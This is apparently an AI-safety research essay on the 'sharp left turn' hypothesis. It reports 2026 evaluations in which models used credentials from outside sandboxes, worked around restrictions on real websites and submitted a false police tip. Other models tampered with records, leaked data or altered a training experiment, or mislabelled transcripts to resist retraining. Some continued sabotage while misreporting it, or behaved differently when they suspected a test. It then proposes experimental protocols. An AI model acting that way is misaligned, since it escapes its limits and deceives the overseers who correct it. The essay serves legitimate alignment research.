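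In the next models, alignment improved greatly on one measure while capability rose. Anthropic put several of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that Mythos 5.2 became better at finding security flaws. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

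In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases where Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune also reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so this kind of failure does not require frontier capability.

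### Failures that come and go between generations

Other tests show no steady trend in either direction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies for serious misbehaviour by giving them fictional jobs with access to files, email and other tools. In the first scenario, the model disapproves of a training experiment it has been assigned, and may block or alter it without permission. In the second, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a payment to himself. In the third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the model may leak confidential information to outsiders. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misbehaviour for four successive versions of Claude Opus.

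| Model | Altered or blocked the experiment | Tampered with financial records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 was the worst of the four models in two scenarios, and Opus 4.7 was the worst in the third. All four told the team when they interfered with the experiment, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. But Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. A result of 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%, and the researchers developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, which makes those models look worse.

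The fourth test bears more directly on the hypothesis because it concerns whether a model will interfere with training to protect its values. A model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system, and labelled whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The right label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that Anthropic would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said that Anthropic would instead use transcripts with the opposite label for this purpose, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Under the first prompt, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 gave the wrong label 62.2%, 83.3% and 74.4% of the time.

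OpenMind's system would also resist correction, but these models resisted changes to a refusal that their developers might well want to keep. The behaviour was also easy to reduce. With a stricter definition of the labels, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7% of the time and openly declined to choose in most of the other cases.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from UK AISI, reports similarly mixed results for four Claude models. None sabotaged the research unprompted. When AISI gave them a task history in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's account of its work contradicted its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and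 Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability may have made Mythos Preview better at concealment, but AISI does not know the cause.

### Low risk because of limited capability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

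A safety argument based on limited capability gets weaker with every new model, and a capability jump could remove it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### New alignment training for each model

The main problem with comparing generations is that developers redo the alignment training each time, whereas Soares's hypothesis is about old training that fails. Anthropic can change a new model's training to correct faults it found in the last one. The fall in sandbox-crossing from 39% to 3.1% may therefore show how well Anthropic can repair a known fault, and reveal very little about whether Mythos 5's alignment would have survived a sudden jump to Mythos 5.2's capabilities.

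Companies also choose which models to release. If a model's alignment failed badly during development, the company would probably retrain it, and outsiders might see only the repaired version.

The repairs bear on the hypothesis's third claim, that humans cannot intervene in time. In 2026, developers and outside testers noticed serious misbehaviour, investigated it and had better-behaved models within months. But Mythos 5 did not try to stop Anthropic from training its successors, and no one had to act within hours or days to fix the problem.

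### Models that suspect a test

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI recreated the July incident, but the two organizations disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test.

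Frontier models now very often recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, METR, 2026) compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

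Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. If its overall failure rate is 3%, it must misbehave in 75% of the runs where it suspects nothing. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but if suspicion changes behaviour, a model with a low overall failure rate can still misbehave often when it doesn't suspect a test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by having an AI judge review evidence from inside the model. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An increase of this size could not explain the sandbox results by itself. Even if every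 run shaped by suspicion were safe, a rise from 32% to 43% would reduce a failure rate of 39% only to about 33%. This calculation uses the figure for Opus 5 because there is none for Mythos 5, and it assumes that suspicion shapes choices as often in the sandbox as in the audit. Still, it suggests that some of the improvement came from Anthropic's training.

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Experiments on other models suggest that this awareness can make harmful behaviour either less or more likely. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. But believing that nothing is real can also make a model more willing to do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's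 behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Sometimes a model believes it is in a simulation because the evaluators told it so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The evaluators believed this too, but they had misconfigured the environment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour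 is harder to interpret, particularly because models are becoming more suspicious as they become more capable. If their suspicion were constant, it would distort every generation's results by a similar amount, and the trend might still be informative.

### Two readings of 2026

On one reading, the hypothesis has had a fair chance to come true and has not. Models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to scoring most of the available points in eight months, and nobody has reported a general collapse of alignment. Alignment improved after the worst episode, that of Mythos 5. This counts against the view that any large gain in capability breaks alignment, and gives modest support to the view that developers can improve alignment along with capability.

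On the other reading, the gains have not yet been the kind Soares had in mind. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. People still choose the training data, inspect the results and decide what to build next, so they remain part of the loop that Byrnes considers decisive. Their part may be shrinking, since METR estimates that AI has already made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

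The second reading is hard to refute with this kind of evidence, because Soares expects good alignment results before a turn. But it also has support from METR, which examined the models and safeguards and attributed the low risk in July mainly to limited capability, without assuming that a sharp left turn would ever happen.

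## What an experiment would need to count as an analogue

Successive frontier models differ in both capability and alignment training, so comparing them cannot show how a capability jump affects alignment. A laboratory experiment can change one and hold the other fixed. It would have to meet eight criteria to count as an analogue of a sharp left turn. Each criterion guards against a mistake that would be easy to make with existing experiments.

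### Before the jump

The model must have the alignment property before the capability jump, including in situations its alignment training did not cover. Otherwise an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the jump destroyed a property the model never had.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, as a harmless stand-in for a rule that developers might want a model to follow everywhere. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question, such as requests for gift advice. If it had also become much more capable in the meantime, an experimenter could easily have blamed the jump for the missing boxes. When every training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. Experimenters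 therefore have to measure how far a trained rule extends, because it is hard to guess from the training data.

At least some of the test situations must also be ones the weaker model could already face, like OpenMind's video games. Only failures in those situations would show that the jump in capability broke alignment the model already had.

### The jump itself

The jump must appear under a continuous metric and in training runs with different random seeds. Otherwise, it could be an artifact of the scoring rule or of one lucky run. Repeating the test on one model does not meet the second requirement. Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four seeds, but they used published checkpoints, so they could not repeat the pretraining.

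Alignment needs a continuous metric too, and the obvious one can mislead. As a model improves, it produces less nonsense, so the probability of every sensible answer tends to rise. Suppose the probability of a refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.40 while the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The model gives harmful answers four times as often, but it still prefers refusing by two to one. The log-odds,

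ln[P(aligned answer) / P(misaligned answer)],

stay at ln 2 throughout and so show that the preference has not changed.

The gain must also reach domains that the training did not cover. A model that suddenly masters only one skill is not an example of what the hypothesis describes. The experimenter should therefore choose several unrelated tests beforehand and keep anything resembling them out of the training data.

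The data that cause the capability jump must not also train the model for or against the alignment property. Otherwise, an experimenter might attribute to greater capability a change that the examples or the reward caused directly. In the charter experiment, 164 examples favouring profit were enough to make a model abandon its charter.

An experimenter can check this for reinforcement learning with the covariance formula from Cho and colleagues. Before training, the experimenter samples many answers from the model and compares how often the rewarded and unrewarded ones are aligned. If 90% of the unrewarded answers are aligned but only 70% of the rewarded ones are, training will favour misaligned answers. The experimenter needs to repeat the comparison during training because the model's answers change. Even equal rates would not rule out spillover between prompts, since training on ordinary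 instruction data can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful requests.

### The failure

After the jump, the model must still be able to carry out the aligned behaviour when asked explicitly or given a few examples. This condition rules out an ordinary loss of capability, and Shah and colleagues set much the same one for goal misgeneralization.

Domingues and colleagues made a similar check in their work on emergent misalignment. They flagged any fine-tuned model whose general capability fell more than 5 percentage points below its base model's. The check was useful because, for some behaviours, larger drops in capability tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour. They also compared models trained on content that induces misalignment with controls trained under similar conditions on other content. The first group lost 1.36 points of capability on average, and the controls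 gained 0.14. Since capability was so nearly equal, the larger change in the first group's behaviour must have come mostly from the content.

The failing model must also coherently pursue something else. Otherwise an experimenter could mistake a model that has become unreliable for one with a new aim. Suppose a model stops following the charter and has five crews to choose from. If it chooses at random, it will pick the cheapest about 20% of the time. If it picks the cheapest 90% of the time, including when the voyages are described in unfamiliar ways, it is fairly clearly pursuing low cost. The pattern should persist over many checkpoints, since some changes during training soon reverse.

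Next, the experimenter should repeat the original alignment training on the more capable model and test it again, because Claim 2 of the hypothesis is that alignment techniques stop working, not only that their effects wear off. Yong and Bach restored one reasoning model's refusals with 50 safety examples, so the technique still worked in that case. A model that relearned the rule in the training situations but kept breaking it elsewhere would be closer to the hypothesis.

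Finally, the experimenter must decide in advance which results would count against the hypothesis. After a negative result, a supporter can always say that the jump was too small or the model too simple. After a positive one, a critic can say that the alignment was too shallow from the start. Either objection could be right, but it is much more credible if the person made it before seeing the result.

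### The gradual-gain control

The most important comparison is with a copy of the model that reaches the same capability gradually. Suppose the original model's alignment score is 0.90 before a jump in capability and 0.60 after it. If the copy ends at 0.80, suddenness accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 drop.

The remaining 0.10 could come from the greater capability or simply from further training. A third copy, which receives a similar amount of training but gains no capability, would help to separate these. If it ended at 0.87, the full breakdown would be:

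| Comparison | Difference in alignment | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0.90) and no gain (0.87) | 0.03 | Further training |
| No gain (0.87) and gradual gain (0.80) | 0.07 | Greater capability |
| Gradual gain (0.80) and sudden gain (0.60) | 0.20 | Suddenness |

The figures are invented, and real ones would be noisy. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, ten runs of each kind would only narrow the effect of suddenness to between about 0.06 and 0.34. Testing each model on more questions would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs.

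A difference of zero between the sudden and gradual copies would not refute the whole hypothesis, because claim 1b, that the change is abrupt, is optional. If both copies fell to 0.60, suddenness would have done no extra harm, but greater capability would still have broken alignment. If neither fell further than the copy with no gain, the result would count against claim 2 for that kind of jump.

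The experimenter also has to decide whether to continue alignment training during the gain. If neither copy receives any, the comparison shows whether the route to a capability matters in itself. In practice, developers whose model improved slowly would also have time to notice and correct problems. A second version of the experiment could test this advantage by allowing corrections at regular intervals, which would give the gradual copy more of them. Combining the two versions would make it impossible to tell whether the route or the extra corrections had mattered.

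### A cheap protocol

A small experiment could be based on modular addition, the task in which grokking is best understood. Given two numbers, the network should output their sum modulo 113, unless a special marker follows them, in which case it should output a "stop" symbol. This stopping rule is the alignment property. The experiment would test whether the rule still extends to new pairs of numbers once the arithmetic does.

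1. Set aside 5,000 of the 12,769 possible pairs for testing. Train a small transformer on 1,000 of the others, both with and without the marker, until it has memorized the answers. Check that it also stops at the marker on the test pairs, which it can't yet add.
2. Make three copies and continue training them without any marked examples. Give one copy the same 1,000 pairs, which should be too few for it to generalize. Give another about 3,800, roughly the number that produced a late jump in the original experiment. Give the last about 7,500, which should make its accuracy on new pairs rise more gradually.
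3. At close intervals, measure the probability of the right sum on unmarked test pairs and the probability of stopping on marked ones.
4. Once the second and third copies can add equally well, train all three on the original marked examples again and repeat the tests.
5. Repeat everything with at least 20 random seeds.

Trial runs would have to settle the exact numbers of pairs. The three copies differ only in how many unmarked pairs they see, and none of those pairs shows what to do at a marker. If a copy fails to stop and gives the right sum, that would suggest that the new arithmetic circuit had overridden the rule. A random number would suggest that the rule had only decayed.

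Weight decay would make the network forget the marker whether or not its arithmetic improved. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a weight that no training example uses shrinks by a thousandth at every step, and after 10,000 steps it has less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. The experimenter should therefore freeze the weights that represent the marker. Other parts of the rule might still fade, and the experimenter could measure how much in the copy that never learns to add. If the rule disappeared in that copy too, the experimenter could keep a few marked pairs in the training data. Because those pairs would reinforce the rule, its survival would then be less informative, while its failure would be more so.

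Experimenters should record their predictions before the first run. The result could reasonably count in favour of the hypothesis if the copy with the late jump stopped at least 20 percentage points less often than the copy with no gain, and most of its failures were correct sums. An average difference of less than 5 points would count against it. The copy with the gradual gain would show whether any effect depended on suddenness.

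Even a clear positive result would have narrow implications. The experiment tests only whether forming a general procedure displaces a rule the network learned earlier. The network gains one skill in one domain, so the experiment fails the criterion of breadth by design. The network also has no goal that stopping would frustrate, so it has no instrumental reason to resist. If the rule survived, this would provide almost no evidence about a system that understood shutdown and had a reason to avoid it.

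### How existing experiments compare

The table shows where each of the main existing experiments comes closest to the criteria and where it most clearly falls short.

| Experiment | Closest match | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues' addition network | A sudden gain with a known mechanism | There is no alignment property |
| Wen and colleagues' pretraining checkpoints | Abrupt changes under a continuous metric | The changes reverse, and alignment training comes only later |
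| Betley and colleagues' insecure code | Good behaviour fails in many subjects | The examples demonstrate bad behaviour |
| Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent | The agent competently pursues the wrong goal | It never learned the right one |
| Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent | Greater skill causes the failure | Its earlier restraint was only clumsiness |
| Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models | A measured gain appears on demand | Nobody measured alignment |
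| Yan and colleagues' thinking mode | Accuracy and harmful answers rise together | Harmful answers also rise without a gain in mathematics |
| Shao and colleagues' agent with notes | Refusals fall without harmful examples | Nobody measured the gain in programming |
| Baines and colleagues' charter | A trained property gives way to a coherent alternative | Some examples reward the alternative, and there is no jump |
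| de la Fuente and Conmy's harmless training | Alignment falls as a science score rises | The model is recovering an old ability |
| Cho and colleagues' reinforcement learning | The reward concerns only correct answers | The safer models barely improve |
| OpenAI's stories about aligned AIs | Capability training contains no safety reward | The stories never clearly affect agent tasks |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward hacking | Misbehaviour spreads to unrelated tests | The reward favours cheating |
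| Højmark and colleagues' o3 checkpoints | A coherent aim grows during capability training | There is no earlier safety training to undo |
| Successive Claude models | Capability gains are large and broad | Anthropic repeats alignment training for each model |

In most of the experiments with the clearest capability jumps, the model has no alignment property to lose. The experiments in which trained alignment clearly fails tend to lack a jump or to train the model to fail. None of the experiments includes a control in which the model gains the same capability gradually, even where one would be fairly easy to add. For example, an experimenter could train password-locked models to imitate a series of progressively stronger models.

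### Whether systems before the turn are informative

Some supporters of the hypothesis would doubt that even an experiment meeting all these criteria could reassure anyone. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not count as evidence against the hypothesis. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no particular reason to think enhanced chimps would be more willing to remove their hunger drives once they understood genetic fitness. Similarly, a model that is easier to train before the turn need not be safer after it. Soares admits that sceptics of the danger may remain unconvinced until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. A full superintelligence that had not taken a sharp left turn would convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be much use.

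Critics object to this way of arguing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the book's sharp division between the times before and after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone "anti empirical". Any alignment progress would come from the time before, so apparently none of it could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds.

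The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted by a participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, contains an analogy. Someone considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country might first make him the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, good behaviour by an AI that cannot take over would reveal little about what it would do if it could, and researchers would find it hard to fake that opportunity convincingly.

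One participant replied that there will be many Bobs, whose ability and responsibility will increase gradually, and that their failures should become visible long before any of them could take over. They did not believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run on 200,000 GPUs. Another answered that some techniques for improving capability reportedly work well at small scale and then stop working, and that models often look good until optimization becomes strong.

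The supplement is right that no safe experiment can include a real chance to take over the world. But the hypothesis is also that a large gain in capability during training tends to break alignment properties that were working. If this results from how networks generally learn, it might also happen in systems that pose no danger. If it depends entirely on the system recognizing that it could win, small experiments won't reproduce it, and supporters who believe this version should say so.

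A positive result would be more informative than a negative one. Suppose someone thinks a small experiment has a 10% chance of producing a turn if the hypothesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Seeing a turn would multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. Seeing none would multiply them by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. Ten negative results would cut the odds by more than half if the experiments were independent, but experiments on similar small models probably would not be. Negative results would still be evidence against the hypothesis, but progress from them is likely to be slow.

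People who accept the hypothesis can also say in advance what evidence would matter to them. In the same discussion, one participant wanted to see models that almost never fail at alignment tasks within their ability, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Either would substantially change this person's expectations, though probably not their overall view. Another participant warned against aiming for zero failures, because a falling failure rate will seem like progress even if the underlying problem is no closer to being solved.

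*It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* suggests that the usefulness of early evidence depends on when turns begin. If they begin in weak models, researchers can study many harmless failures. If they begin only in models far beyond human ability, researchers can first use powerful, still-aligned models to help with the problem. The post considers a first turn near human level the most dangerous case, because researchers could do neither. It recommends placing weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so that researchers can study the failures early. Finding no turns in weak models would be less reassuring if the first turn comes near human level, since weak models would show none in that case either.

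### Building in the failure

Another objection is that researchers learn nothing from the failure of a model they trained to fail. This is largely correct if they want to know whether sharp left turns happen by default, because constructing one shows only that they are possible.

Building the failure into a model can also distort its other behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. On average, the models kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Training new models on the same rules by direct preference optimization repaired much of this damage. In another set of models, two versions showed the target behaviour equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary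 conversation, which an experimenter who measured only the target behaviour would have missed.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a model organism keeps its general ability and natural output as well as showing the intended behaviour. They also suggest blending its weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the one trained to show the behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. A lower q keeps the organism closer to the original but weakens the behaviour. For a study of the sharp left turn, the same checks would help to ensure that an apparent change of aim was not just damage from fine-tuning.

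The objection is much weaker if researchers build in the alignment property and the capability jump but not the failure. They still choose the conditions, as in any experiment, but the training does not determine whether alignment fails, which is why the requirement for neutral data matters so much.

A deliberately built failure can also serve as a positive control. Before looking for a natural turn, an experimenter could train a model to abandon its charter when a password unlocks its full ability, then ask colleagues to test the model without telling them about the planted failure. If their tests missed it, finding nothing in an ordinary model with the same tests would be little evidence that the model had no such failure.

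### Small models and the wrong kind of generality

The objection from generality is harder to answer. Byrnes writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that artificial general intelligence is about being able to figure out how to do new things, not about already knowing how to do many things. A network that learns to add modulo 113 cannot do this, and a password-locked model that suddenly does well in ten subjects is only using what it already knew. A model could therefore meet the breadth criterion by scoring well in many domains and still lack the open-ended learning that Byrnes expects to cause the turn.

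A better test of this version would measure how quickly a model learns in a domain that is new to it. Researchers could invent a field with its own rules, as Baines and colleagues did with Python 4, and let the model experiment in it and keep notes. A jump of the right kind should let the model keep improving after it has used up the information it started with. Researchers could run two copies, one working alone and the other with people regularly reviewing its notes, and ensure that both reached the same ability. If alignment fell further in the unsupervised copy, that would be evidence for Byrnes's account, even if neither copy improved suddenly.

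Researchers can still use small models to study particular mechanisms, such as whether a new general procedure displaces older rules. Repeating one experiment at several sizes is the best way to connect the results to larger systems. If the effect of a sudden capability gain on alignment grew steadily with model size, a small effect in the smallest model would be worrying. If the effect stayed near zero across a thousandfold range of sizes, it would be less likely to appear suddenly at the next size, though it still could if it depended on an ability that none of the tested models had.

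At some point, making the experiment more realistic also makes it more dangerous. In the discussion of *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, one side argued that researchers could safely contain even a human-level system in a simulation if it knew nothing about the outside world. The other side expected such systems to learn from huge collections of human writing, and thought a system like that might persuade or bribe someone in the laboratory to connect it to the internet. Removing that knowledge would make the system easier to contain but less like the ones developers build. Experimenters could begin with models that clearly cannot escape and move to more capable ones only while their containment and monitoring still work. This leaves a gap of unknown size between the most capable model they can test safely and the first one that might take a sharp left turn.
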